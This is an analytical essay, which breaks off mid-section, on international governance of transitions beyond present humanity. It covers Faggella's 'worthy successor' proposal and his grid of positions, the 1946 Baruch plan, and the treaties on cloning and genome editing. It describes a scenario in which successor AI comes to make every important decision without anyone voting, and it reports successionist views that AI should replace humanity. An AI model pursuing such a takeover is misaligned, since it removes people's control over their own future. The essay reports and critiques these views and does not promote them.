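# International cooperation on deciding what should come after present-day humanity

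## What would be decided, and the case for deciding it together

A transition beyond current human potential is a change after which the most capable beings are no longer humans as they are now. Writers on the subject mostly have three kinds of change in mind. Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise human capacities above the normal range rather than to treat disease. An example would be editing an embryo's genes so that the child grows up cleverer than anyone now alive. A digital mind is one that runs on a computer. In the version that the roboticist Hans Moravec made famous in 1988, a machine copies a person's brain into software, and the person, or something that believes it is that person, continues to live in that form. Successor AI is an AI that takes over from humans as the main shaper of the future, whether or not humans wanted that. For example, a company might build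 an AI system that designs better AI systems, and after a few rounds of this, governments and firms could be leaving every important decision to the newest one without anyone having voted for it.

No international body is responsible for choosing among these changes or rejecting all of them. The Millennium Project points out in *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can do, has no agreed framework like those for nuclear energy and civil aviation.

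An agreement about a technology can set its direction (where it should lead), its pace, or restraints on what anyone may do with it. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States agreed on a direction in 2006, when they committed to building ITER, an experimental reactor meant to show that nuclear fusion can supply energy. Five naval powers agreed on a pace in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, when they promised, with a few exceptions, to start no new battleships for ten years. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a restraint. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons but does not restrict the rest of biology. Agreeing on a direction for humanity would be much harder than agreeing on ITER, whose members only had to agree that fusion power was desirable.

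### Faggella's proposal

Daniel Faggella, founder of the AI market research company Emerj, makes the plainest case for a joint decision in his essay *The International Governance of AI*, subtitled "We Unite or We Fight". He wrote it after Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, which he saw as the start of an open contest to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work). He wants humanity to decide globally "what it should turn itself into" before rival powers settle the matter by force.

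On technology, he expects both super-powerful AI and serious cognitive enhancement through brain-computer links to become viable between about 2040 and 2060. On morality, he holds that the arrival of minds with a far greater ability to understand would be the most consequential event ever to happen on earth. On power, he assumes that people always act in their own interest, a view philosophers call psychological egoism. He concludes that any new technology leads by default to an arms race, and that an arms race over these technologies could end in a war that kills everybody. He sees technology as a sped-up form of evolution that nobody can stop, so the best humanity can do is slow it and guide it.

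Faggella therefore proposes a world body with two tasks, which he calls steering and transparency. For steering, the body would keep a "living" map of the futures that humanity might move towards, preferable and otherwise, with buy-in from the world's public as well as its leaders. For transparency, it would set standards for the lawful development and use of these technologies, and a global task force would detect and deter stockpiling, aggression and recklessness. He concedes that these arrangements would have to be vastly more complex than nuclear non-proliferation agreements.

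To draw the map, people would work backwards in five steps:

1. They settle their ultimate goals and values, however distant.
2. They sort scenarios for the next 100 to 200 years into preferable and non-preferable ones.
3. They do the same for the next 20 to 60 years.
4. They work out which policies and international norms would have to be in place now to reach the good near-term scenarios.
5. They decide what part individuals, nations and organisations should play in shaping those scenarios.

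The weakest part of the plan is probably its order, which starts with the question people disagree on most and makes everything else wait for the answer. Faggella himself writes near the end that agreement on preferable futures is "probably impossible", as is agreement on how to regulate the technologies. He dismisses the hope of converting everyone to a single moral good as childish. Instead, he wants an international order that benefits humanity broadly and hedges against selfish motives, but he does not design one. The measures he does name are mild, given that he has just described humans as incurably selfish. They are machine translation, freer communication across borders, student exchanges, conferences and more democracies.

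### The worthy successor and the matrix

Faggella has his own preferred outcome for the process, and argues that advanced AI should aim at a "worthy successor", an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. In 2025 he held a symposium on the idea. According to WIRED's report, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, he explained that the event was about a posthuman transition, not AGI that "eternally serves as a tool for humanity".

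Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls people with this view AI successionists. At another of Faggella's symposia, in New York in September 2025, the former congressman Brad Carson objected that AI could just be a tool. Vox reports that Faggella jokingly replied that Carson was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him. If Faggella is right about the rest of the country, and the rest of the world is similar, a fair process at the world body would reject the direction he favours.

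People can welcome a successor to humanity in different ways. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025), separates "pro-extinctionism", the claim that something else should replace our species, from "extinction neutralism", the view that it doesn't much matter whether humans survive once posthumans exist. Joe Carlsmith, who writes on the philosophy of AI risk, has a much milder view. According to the notes to *Joe Carlsmith*, an episode of Faggella's podcast The Trajectory, he describes a successor that is a whole civilisation, which grows wiser with AI among its tools and without any single entity taking over.

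Faggella sorts such positions on a grid of nine squares. He presented it at a conference in Panama City in early 2024, labelling one dimension "What you want" and the other "How you get it" (Wood and Angelica, 2024, *From AGI to BGI*). Soon afterwards, he explained the squares to the technology journalist Koetsier in *After AGI with Dan Faggella*. *The Political Singularity and a Worthy Successor*, by London Futurists, recommends the grid as a way out of the quarrel between "accelerationists" and "doomers", which hides most of the options.

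The columns show the destination. Preservation means that nobody should create anything that comes close to going beyond humanity, whether through brain implants or AI, and that strict rules should forbid it, like those against human cloning. Progression means accepting enhancement and even strong AI, mostly as a tool, as long as something human remains at the core. Ascension is the hope that intelligence will one day be as far above people as people are above amino acids. The rows show the method. Controlled means very tight national and international regulation, which risks authoritarianism. Collaborative means treaties and bodies such as the United Nations, much as today, and open means no regulation.

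| | 1. Preservation | 2. Progression | 3. Ascension |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Controlled | Roman Yampolskiy, on the border with A2 | | |
| B. Collaborative | | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Faggella |
| C. Open | | | Accelerationists |

Faggella chose the placements, except for the accelerationists, whom Koetsier suggested. Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, is open to an eventual ascension but wants it to be gradual. According to Faggella, the computer scientist Yampolskiy holds that posthuman value does not count, however great it might be. Faggella would like to stay in B2 for a while before moving to B3.

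The grid's columns show direction well, but its rows are less clear. "Controlled" covers both a world treaty with inspectors and a government that keeps the technology to itself, which are close to opposites for anyone who wants to decide together. The world body in Faggella's own essay, with its task force against stockpiling, looks more like row A than row B, where he places himself. (He wants the right amount of regulation in general, according to TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*.) The grid has no axis for pace, so his wish to wait has to appear as a move to a different square. It also assumes that the interesting question is how far up to go. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* contrasts an "up wing" of techno-utopians with a "down wing" whose concerns include environmental justice, and sides with the down wing. A down-winger would probably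 reject the upward scale itself rather than choose the preservation column.

### A century of plans for world order

The wish to remake humanity under international supervision is about a hundred years old. *Cosmos-Politanism* (Bell and Taillandier, 2024) traces it through the history of transhumanism, the movement to radically improve humans through technology. In 1924 the British geneticist J.B.S. Haldane predicted that the embryos of "superior" men and women would be grown outside the womb. He thought that improvement would come first to Europe and America, coordinated by a powerful supranational organisation such as the League of Nations. Five years later the Marxist crystallographer J.D. Bernal looked forward to rule by an "aristocracy of scientific intelligence". He expected most enhanced humans to leave for space, while the rest of humanity might live on in a human zoo, managed so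 well that they would not notice they were in one.

Julian Huxley, who popularised the word transhumanism, was the first head of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture. He hoped it would speed the growth of a single world culture and so prepare the way for political unity. In the 1970s the futurist F.M. Esfandiary wanted a UN-sponsored World Child Center to plan procreation for the whole planet. The libertarians around Max More, from the late 1980s on, wanted no state and looked for places without one on the open sea, in cyberspace and in outer space. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom took the opposite approach with what he calls a singleton, a single decision-making entity at the highest level, which might take the form of an AI that enforces treaties. On Faggella's grid, Bernal would sit in A3, Huxley somewhere around B2 and More in C3.

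Bell and Taillandier argue that most of these people are vanguardists, meaning that they give a scientific or economic elite the job of identifying humanity's priorities. In his essay, Faggella differs from them, at least in principle, because he wants the world's public to have a say in the map.

### The argument, premise by premise

Faggella does not set out his case as a formal argument. Put into order, it runs roughly like this:

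1. A transition beyond current human potential is likely.
2. The possible transitions differ greatly in value.
3. Competition selects badly among them.
4. A joint process would select better.
5. Such a process is feasible.
6. Therefore the world should set one up.

Faggella's case for premise 1 is close to a truism. Every species either dies out or evolves into something else, so given enough time the most intelligent beings will not be human. That may well be so, but "enough time" could be a million years, which is too distant to justify founding a world body. The argument needs a transition within the lifetime of institutions that people could set up now, and the essay supports that only with forecasts. Others expect the change sooner, including Zweibelson (2026), who predicts in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the future of war, that AI will exceed human cognitive ability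 within a decade or less. By contrast, Faggella told Koetsier that most of the senior business people he meets don't take the subject seriously and expect their children to be enjoying the family lake house in twenty years. Premise 1 is still the easiest of the five to defend, since a moderate probability is enough to justify some preparation. Its main weakness is that it lumps the routes together. If successor AI arrives long before serious enhancement does, most of the options will be gone before anyone can choose among them.

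Almost everyone would accept premise 2, but they would have different rankings of futures in mind. Yampolskiy gives a future without humans no value, Faggella thinks it might hold the greatest good there is, and an extinction neutralist is indifferent to the difference that matters most to Yampolskiy. If no ranking is correct, the premise amounts to the claim that each party cares a great deal which future it gets, which is a reason to expect a fight but not to expect that discussion will find the best future. This is a problem for Faggella, who holds both that the transition is the most morally consequential event of all time and that there is no universal "right" in morality. A defender can reply that people who disagree about the best future may still agree on which ones to avoid, since hardly anyone wants a war that kills everybody. This saves the premise, but it supports only agreement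 on restraint, and the proposal was to agree on a direction.

Premise 3 rests on race dynamics, the pressure on rivals to be less cautious because each fears that the other will get there first. A race rewards speed, which has no obvious connection with building something that deserves to inherit the earth. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, uses game theory to argue that the struggle for control of AGI may be a greater danger than AGI itself, much as passengers fighting over the steering wheel can crash a car. Bostrom has a slower process in mind, and Bell and Taillandier report his doubt that an "invisible hand" would preserve leisure and play, which people value but which give no competitive advantage.

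But competition is also how people find out what works. Rivals try different things, and when one fails, the others remain. Faggella's own list of challenges includes the possibility that an ungoverned scramble, and the conflict that follows, might produce a vastly more capable AI with a better chance of surviving and populating the galaxy. That is not clearly a bad result for someone in the ascension column. The premise is most convincing about competition without rules, and "unite or fight" leaves out the cases in between, in which states compete within limits they have accepted.

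The case for a joint decision is much stronger for successor AI than for genetic enhancement. Until one starts to worry about falling behind, one country can permit enhancement while another forbids it, and each can see how the other's children turn out. Successor AI doesn't allow this comparison because, as the Millennium Project notes, an AGI that one actor deploys could affect everyone.

The most serious objections are to premise 4, and some of them are mundane. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favours a joint project under a coalition of democracies, but raises concerns about bureaucracy, worse decisions and concentration of power. On concentration of power, it rates the joint project below well-regulated private development.

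History supplies a harsher objection. Suppose the League of Nations had taken Haldane's advice. He criticized mainstream eugenics and Nazi racial science, yet he still wanted to prevent the "inevitably inefficient one per cent" of the population from being born. Huxley, who would later run UNESCO, was also a eugenicist. A world body of the 1930s that consulted eminent biologists might have written their mistakes into human heredity everywhere at once. The danger is lock-in, where nobody can later undo an early choice. A race between rivals can also end in lock-in, as Faggella fears when he writes that the winner may found the final human empire. So for successor AI, the objection applies both to a race and to a world body. For enhancement, it counts mainly against the world body, because rivals who make different mistakes can learn from one another, which they couldn't do under a single global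 policy.

A decision is legitimate when the people it binds accept it as rightful, usually because they or their representatives had a fair part in making it. Later generations can have no part in this decision, though they would live with it longest. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas made a related argument that genetic engineering would jeopardise equality and autonomy. Taken strictly, the objection would rule out too much, because every generation settles things for the next when it builds cities or burns coal. A race would also bind future people, and without consulting most people alive today. But the objection is still a strong reason to prefer choices that the next generation can reverse and to put off the ones it can't. Proposals for a long reflection, a period of safety in which humanity works out its values before taking irreversible steps, rest on the same idea.

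Faggella himself comes close to giving up premise 5. Besides the lack of agreement on goals, he notes that the technology moves faster than a bureaucracy can, that forecasting its risks is essentially impossible, and that AI is "just code", which makes it hard to govern in the open. The last problem is one of verification, or checking that the other parties to an agreement comply. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after signing it. Zweibelson doubts that conventional strategic or military frameworks can contain AGI at all. Faggella's view of human psychology raises another obstacle, because if people always act selfishly, the delegates to the world body will too.

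Selfish parties do make agreements when it serves their interests. Wood (2024) argues in *A bump on the road* that powerful leaders need to see that constraining potentially catastrophic technology is in their mutual self-interest. Faggella expects a "Political Singularity", the moment when the public realises that no other political question matters as much as whether, and on what conditions, to create an AI with godlike powers. That moment had not come by the time of the Panama City conference, where Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project described his efforts to interest UN representatives in AGI, which Wood and Angelica call an uphill struggle. If leaders accept Wood's argument, they could agree on restraint and perhaps on pace, but the argument gives them no reason to adopt somebody else's direction.

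### Five questions

"The world decides" might mean a vote of the UN General Assembly, a deal between the United States and China, or a poll of all humanity, and the objections are stronger against some of these than others. Such schemes differ on five questions.

1. Who decides? Legitimacy depends mostly on this.
2. What exactly do they decide? They may settle a direction, a pace or a restraint, and agreement on one does not bring agreement on the others.
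3. By what rule? Unanimity protects dissenters, but it hands every party a veto, and where the alternative is a race a veto means that the race goes on.
4. How does anyone check compliance?
5. Can people revise the decision later? Revision guards against lock-in but also lets parties walk away. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the Washington Naval Treaty, and the limits lapsed two years later.

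Faggella answers most of these questions in his essay. The world's public and its leaders would decide, in some combination he leaves open. They would set direction through the map and restraint through the standards, a task force would check compliance, and the map would stay open to constant adjustment. He doesn't specify a decision rule, although a great deal depends on it because agreement is "probably impossible". Some people will lose the vote on what humanity should become, and he gives them no reason to go along with the result.

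## Atomic energy in 1946: the plan for an international owner

In 1946 the United States proposed a world body somewhat like Faggella's, and the proposal reached a vote in a United Nations commission. An international authority would have taken over atomic energy, from the uranium mine to the bomb laboratory. The plan was mostly a restraint on weapons, and nobody was asking what humanity should become. It failed even though almost everybody wanted the new sources of power and better medicine that it was also meant to promote.

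In November 1945, three months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate defence against atomic weapons and that no nation could keep a monopoly on them. In December the Soviet Union joined Britain and the United States in proposing a UN Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly created in January 1946. The State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson to prepare the American position, and the committee gave the problem to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, chaired the group. The other members were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and three senior men at New Jersey Bell, Monsanto and General Electric. After about seven weeks they delivered *A Report on the International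 Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), by Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, which historians usually call the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

### Why inspection alone would fail

The consultants started with the idea most people had at the time, a treaty banning the bomb with inspectors to enforce it, but unanimously gave it up. Peaceful and military work share most of their steps, and a reactor built for power can also make plutonium for a bomb. An inspector who finds a plant running therefore has to discover what its owners intend to do with the product.

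Inspection also had practical problems. Guarding a single large uranium separation plant against theft would take an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters and keep track of where scientists worked. Good scientists would not want a job looking for bad faith. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind, and could hardly look for a factory that used a principle they didn't know about.

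But the consultants thought rivalry was the main problem. If every nation may run its own reactors and has only promised not to make bombs, each will suspect the others, and that suspicion is a reason to start a secret programme. More inspectors would not solve this, and might make it worse by questioning a nation's good faith in front of its own citizens.

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, do all the mining and refining, and run the plants that made material fit for bombs. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives. Nations and private firms would keep the safer activities, under licence: radioactive tracers for medicine, small research reactors, and power reactors running on "denatured" fuel, which is hard to turn into a bomb. The consultants estimated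 that about half of all atomic power might end up in national or private hands.

This makes verification much easier. A simple ban would allow uranium mining and outlaw only the misuse of the uranium, whereas the plan would make any mine not run by the Authority illegal, whatever the miners intended. Barnard and colleagues called the opening of such a mine a "red light", which other countries could act on without waiting to see where the ore went. The Authority's staff would also be the best informed people in the field, and would visit national laboratories as engineers offering help.

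The Authority could not have defended its plants against the army of the country they stood in. The consultants therefore wanted to spread plants and stockpiles around the world, so that if one nation seized those on its soil, the others would still have those on theirs. They also expected the line between dangerous and safe activities to move as science advanced, and they wanted a charter that let the Authority redraw it. They did not settle whether such changes would need approval from the member states, a UN organ such as the Security Council, or only the Authority itself.

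### Baruch's changes

President Truman gave the job of presenting the plan to Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had advised earlier presidents. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman refused any agreement that would eliminate American bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own. Baruch addressed the Commission on 14 June 1946, in a speech reprinted as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He kept the Authority, but made four changes:

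- He added punishment. The consultants had relied on early warning, which would give other nations time to respond. Baruch wanted penalties written into the treaty for five offences, including illegal possession of a bomb and seizure of one of the Authority's plants.
- He took away the veto over these punishments. Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block sanctions, even against itself.
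- He put the American bombs last. The consultants had left the date open, and Acheson's committee called it a decision of the highest policy. Baruch said that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the existing ones only when an adequate system of control was working.
- He loosened the ownership. The Authority would have "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, and its control over mines would vary with the type of deposit.

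Baruch defended the veto clause by arguing that violations would require a quick response. Once the Authority had built plants around the world, a nation that seized one might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He was right about the urgency, but the clause would probably have helped little. Punishing a great power for building atomic bombs means threatening it with war, and countries willing to do that would be unlikely to stop because they lost a vote. The Soviet Union could count on very few votes in the United Nations of 1946, so it had good reason to see the clause as permission for the American side to punish it.

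### Who disarms first

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). According to a press report, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (National Library of New Zealand), the parties would outlaw atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months, and pass laws within six months with severe penalties for violations.

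| | Baruch's order | Gromyko's order |
|---|---|---|
| First | The Authority takes control of uranium everywhere, while the United States releases information in stages | All parties ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks |
| Next | The Authority takes over the dangerous plants and builds others around the world | Each state passes its own penal laws |
| Last | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of those it has | The parties work out international control |
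| Exposed in between | The Soviet Union | The United States |

If the Soviet Union had accepted the order of steps Baruch proposed, it would have had to admit foreign geologists, with a right to return to any region. It would also have had to hand over its uranium and stop its bomb programme, since any mine or reactor outside the Authority's control would have been a crime. Meanwhile, the United States would still have had its bombs and the people who knew how to make them. When its turn came, it could have said that the system of control was not yet adequate. The Soviet Union would then have had no bomb and no programme, and its rivals would have known much more about where its industry was. The consultants had assured American readers that the United States would be in a favourable position "at all times", even if the plan collapsed halfway, and that advantage was a reason for the Soviet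 Union to refuse.

Under Gromyko's sequence, the United States would have destroyed the only atomic bombs in the world within three months, before anyone had the right to inspect the Soviet Union. If the talks on control then failed, the United States would have given up its weapon and learned nothing about the Soviet programme. It had also sent most of its soldiers home, while the Soviet army was still in the middle of Europe. A history by OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, gives this as the reason Washington would not surrender its deterrent without adequate controls. Gromyko's sequence was not very safe for the Soviet Union either, because it would have had only America's word that every bomb was gone.

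In July, Gromyko said that nations would punish violators within their own borders, according to *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report in the Papers Past archive. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, answered with a list of earlier weapons bans that had failed, going back to bans on poisoning wells. By the end of the month, according to *Atomic Energy Control*, also in Papers Past, Gromyko was saying that the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, could impose sanctions as well.

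An obvious compromise would have been for the two sides to take turns, each giving up a little at a time. The consultants had allowed for this, since they thought the timetable affected whether nations would accept the plan, not whether it would work. But the Soviet Union would have given up secrecy, which it could not get back, while the United States would have given up bombs, which it could build again. Later arms control treaties were easier to agree on because both superpowers then had missiles to trade.

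### The vote

The Soviet position changed during the autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, traces the change to October, when the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose any verification at all. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin's permission to propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved two days later. But the inspectors would have belonged to the Security Council system, so the veto would have remained.

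Baruch presented his findings to the Commission on 5 December. The text in the Wilson Center archive (1946) includes a ban on atomic weapons, but only as part of a treaty that also set up control. On paper, then, the two sides wanted many of the same things in a different order. Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, a contemporary account of the closing session, notes that Gromyko had taken no part in the debate since 17 December, saying he needed more time for study. On 30 December (OSTI gives 31 December), the twelve-member Commission approved the report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

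The majority could only send its report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. According to the United Nations record, the Soviet side called the American proposals one-sided and an attempt to secure a monopoly for one country in a 1947 Council debate. OSTI considers the plan dead by early 1947, although the debate continued into 1948.

### Whether any version could have worked

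Scholars disagree about how much the plan's terms mattered. Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) examines the years 1944 to 1951 for lessons about other technologies. Hatz reviews 43 works of this kind in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). According to Hatz, Zaidi and Dafoe see the period as a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. They blame the plan's loss of support on Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring in the United States. Hatz also reports that Boudreaux and colleagues conclude the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to cement American dominance. If so, a more generous offer might have done better.

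The opposite view is that neither government meant to give up the bomb. Stalin had launched a crash programme in August 1945, before there was a plan to reject. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have abandoned the programme, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. The American ambassador in Moscow was also thinking about appearances. In a telegram of 26 June 1946, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, he called Gromyko's proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" and suggested ways of "recapturing moral ascendancy". In the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), Zaidi and Dafoe themselves warn that support for radical schemes can be "tenuous and cynical".

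American politics made it hard to offer generous terms. The United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini in July 1946, during the negotiations. On 1 August Truman signed an Atomic Energy Act that stopped the sharing of atomic information even with Britain, which had helped develop the bomb during the war. Any treaty would also have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

Espionage made agreement harder. Soviet agents had worked inside the Manhattan Project, so Moscow already had some of the knowledge that the Americans were offering to release in stages. In February 1946 Canada arrested members of a Soviet spy ring, which probably made Soviet promises less credible. American intelligence was also trying to learn about the Soviet programme, with much less success. From Moscow's point of view, a geological survey with access to every region would have given the Americans the information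 they lacked.

The sceptics are probably right about any plan that required Stalin to stop before he had a bomb. Gromyko's testimony is late and secondhand, but the crash programme is hard to reconcile with a willingness to stop. A smaller agreement may still have been possible. By the end of 1946 the Soviet Union had accepted inspection in principle, and it made further proposals in June 1947. Nobody found out how serious these offers were, partly because the American side had concluded that inspection without international ownership was useless.

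### What took the plan's place

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the United Nations dissolved the Commission in 1952. The following year President Eisenhower proposed a more modest body in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of atomic energy and checks that countries do not divert material to weapons. It inspects what nations do for themselves, an approach the consultants had thought hopeless, and does not own the world's uranium mines or run its power reactors.

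The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which states began signing in 1968, gave the agency its main task. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons. They promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but the treaty avoids the question of who disarms first by setting no deadline. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and submit to IAEA inspection, and in return they get a right to peaceful atomic energy. Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading.

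Inspection has worked better than the consultants expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. But the inspectors have an easier job than the consultants imagined, since they mostly visit countries that have decided to do without the bomb. Iraq, however, ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Any member can leave on three months' notice, as North Korea said it was doing in 2003. If the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency reports a violation, the case goes to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

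The bargain also has a legitimacy problem. India never joined because it objected to a treaty that allows only some countries to have the bomb. This is a mild case of lock-in, since the 1967 cut-off date still determines which countries those are.

*The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (Signore Galilei, 2026) concludes from this history that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible for superintelligence than a single monopoly. That is a fair reading of nuclear history, but the partial measures left the two strongest powers free to build tens of thousands of warheads, and the world survived because neither used them. The countries that would claim an exemption for successor AI are the ones most likely to build it, and building it may be enough to cause the harm.

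### Technologies without uranium

The consultants knew how much their plan depended on geology. They wrote that if atomic energy could come from "clay or iron", the problem would be vastly more difficult. Uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, rich deposits were rare, and the metal had few commercial uses.

AI is harder than atomic energy to control through its materials. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) contrasts atomic bombs, which are expensive to build and difficult to hide, with AI weapons, which may be neither. This is truer of running a finished system than of training a new one at the frontier, which takes large data centres full of specialised chips. Proposals for AI treaties therefore tend to focus on monitoring chips, as the 1946 plan focused on uranium. Few companies can make the best chips, which gives regulators a bottleneck to control. However,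 chips have countless lawful uses, so owning a stock of them could not be evidence of a violation in the way that owning a uranium mine would have been. Inspectors would have to find out what the owners were doing with them. A treaty could partly solve this problem by making every data centre above a certain size illegal without a licence. Genetic enhancement has no comparable bottleneck, because it uses ordinary laboratory supplies, but its effects would be slower to arrive, since an edited embryo takes some twenty years to become an adult.

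Private ownership is a further difficulty. In 1946 the American government owned its bomb-material plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford and could have transferred them to the Authority. Companies ran the plants under contract, and three of the five consultants came from business, so private involvement was not itself an obstacle. But today's AI companies own their systems, and a government would have to buy them out or compel them before it had anything to hand over. Countries later owned the Intelsat satellites jointly, but Intelsat was a new venture rather than a takeover of an existing industry.

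People also agreed about the danger in 1946, because they had seen what the bomb did to two cities. In an extract in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, Zaidi and Dafoe warn that future technologies may not cause such visceral harm before governments try to control them. *Silicon Sovereigns* found no political will in 2025 for anything as elaborate as an IAEA for AI. Some researchers still want to go further. Hatz describes work by Emery-Xu and colleagues that revives the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of full international control.

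Two parts of that idea would work badly for AI. Spreading plants around the world would have made seizure less dangerous, because a country that took one would still have needed months to make a bomb, and its rivals would have had plants of their own. A country that seized a data centre running a superintelligence might be able to use it immediately. The consultants also insisted that the Authority lead the world in research, including research on explosives, so that nobody could surprise it. The Authority could have learned how to make better bombs without dropping one. But an authority that stayed ahead of everyone in AI would have to build the most capable systems itself, and it might bring about the transition before anybody had decided to have one.

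## Human cloning and genome editing: agreements on altering people

Since the 1990s, states have negotiated over two ways of altering people. Reproductive cloning would produce a child with nearly the same genes as an existing person. Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo, so that the child and the child's descendants carry the change. Editing is an obvious route to inherited enhancement, though neither technique would take humanity beyond its present limits soon. Agreement ought to have been easier than in 1946, because no great power had a cloning programme to protect.

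### Two texts from 1997

In April 1997 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with far more members than the European Union, opened its Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine for signature in Oviedo, Spain (Council of Europe, 1997). According to its account of the drafting, the idea came from a 1990 meeting of justice ministers. The text was therefore ready before Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep, and the Council added a ban on human cloning in a separate protocol in 1998.

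Article 13 of the convention allows an intervention on the human genome only for "preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes", and only if its aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. The first condition is more important for enhancement. It forbids a clinic to edit a consenting adult's muscles to make her stronger than any athlete, even though no child would inherit the change. The second is better known, because it rules out heritable editing even to spare a child a fatal disease. It covers only intended changes, so it still allows ordinary treatments such as chemotherapy, which can damage a patient's sperm as a side effect.

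The convention binds only the states that ratify it, of which there were 29 according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Drawing a line* (2022). Germany and the United Kingdom did not join, though both prohibit heritable editing in their own laws, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing*. British governments found the convention too strict, mainly because it bans the creation of embryos for research, while German critics found it too lax about research on patients who cannot consent. The United States, Canada, Japan and Australia took part in the drafting and could have signed, but did not.

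The convention has no inspectors. Each member must provide penalties in its own law, and the European Court of Human Rights can give opinions on what the text means. Members must re-examine the convention periodically, and they took up Article 13 in November 2020, after gene editing had become cheap and fairly precise. In June 2021 their bioethics committee concluded that the conditions for changing the article "were not met", according to a statement reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society. The committee ended the review by clarifying only how the article applies to research and which purposes it permits, according to the Council of Europe's *Genome editing technologies*.

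UNESCO's members adopted the Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights by acclamation in November 1997. It covers nearly every country but is not legally binding. Article 11 condemns reproductive cloning as contrary to human dignity. The drafters were more cautious about heritable editing. They asked UNESCO's bioethics committee to identify practices that could be contrary to human dignity, and gave "germ-line interventions" as an example. They also described the human genome as the heritage of humanity, but only "in a symbolic sense". Making it a legal heritage might have given humanity a claim to a say in what parents do with their embryos, which no government had offered.

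### The cloning treaty

In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly for a binding treaty against reproductive cloning. They deliberately left out research cloning because they believed that a ban on both could not win the consensus a UN treaty needs, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). Both kinds of cloning start with a scientist replacing an egg's nucleus with one from a body cell. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would then place the resulting embryo in a womb. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, the scientist takes stem cells from the embryo after a few days, which destroys it.

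*Protecting the Endangered Human* (Annas, Andrews and Isasi, 2002) went much further than the French and Germans. It proposed a treaty against both cloning and inheritable alterations, which they saw as a threat to the species. On Faggella's grid of futures, this proposal would fall in the square for preservation by treaty, which he left empty.

The UN talks remained limited to cloning, and countries soon disagreed over the status of the embryo. Costa Rica and the United States led a group that wanted to ban every kind of human cloning. Belgium led a group that wanted to ban reproductive cloning and let each state prohibit, suspend or regulate other kinds. According to Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*, the first group feared that a narrow ban would amount to endorsing research cloning. If human life begins at fertilisation, or at its laboratory equivalent, a treaty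 that allowed this research would allow people to create human beings in order to destroy them. Susan Moore, speaking for the United States in October 2004, called a partial ban "unacceptable", according to The Scientist's *UN delays cloning vote*.

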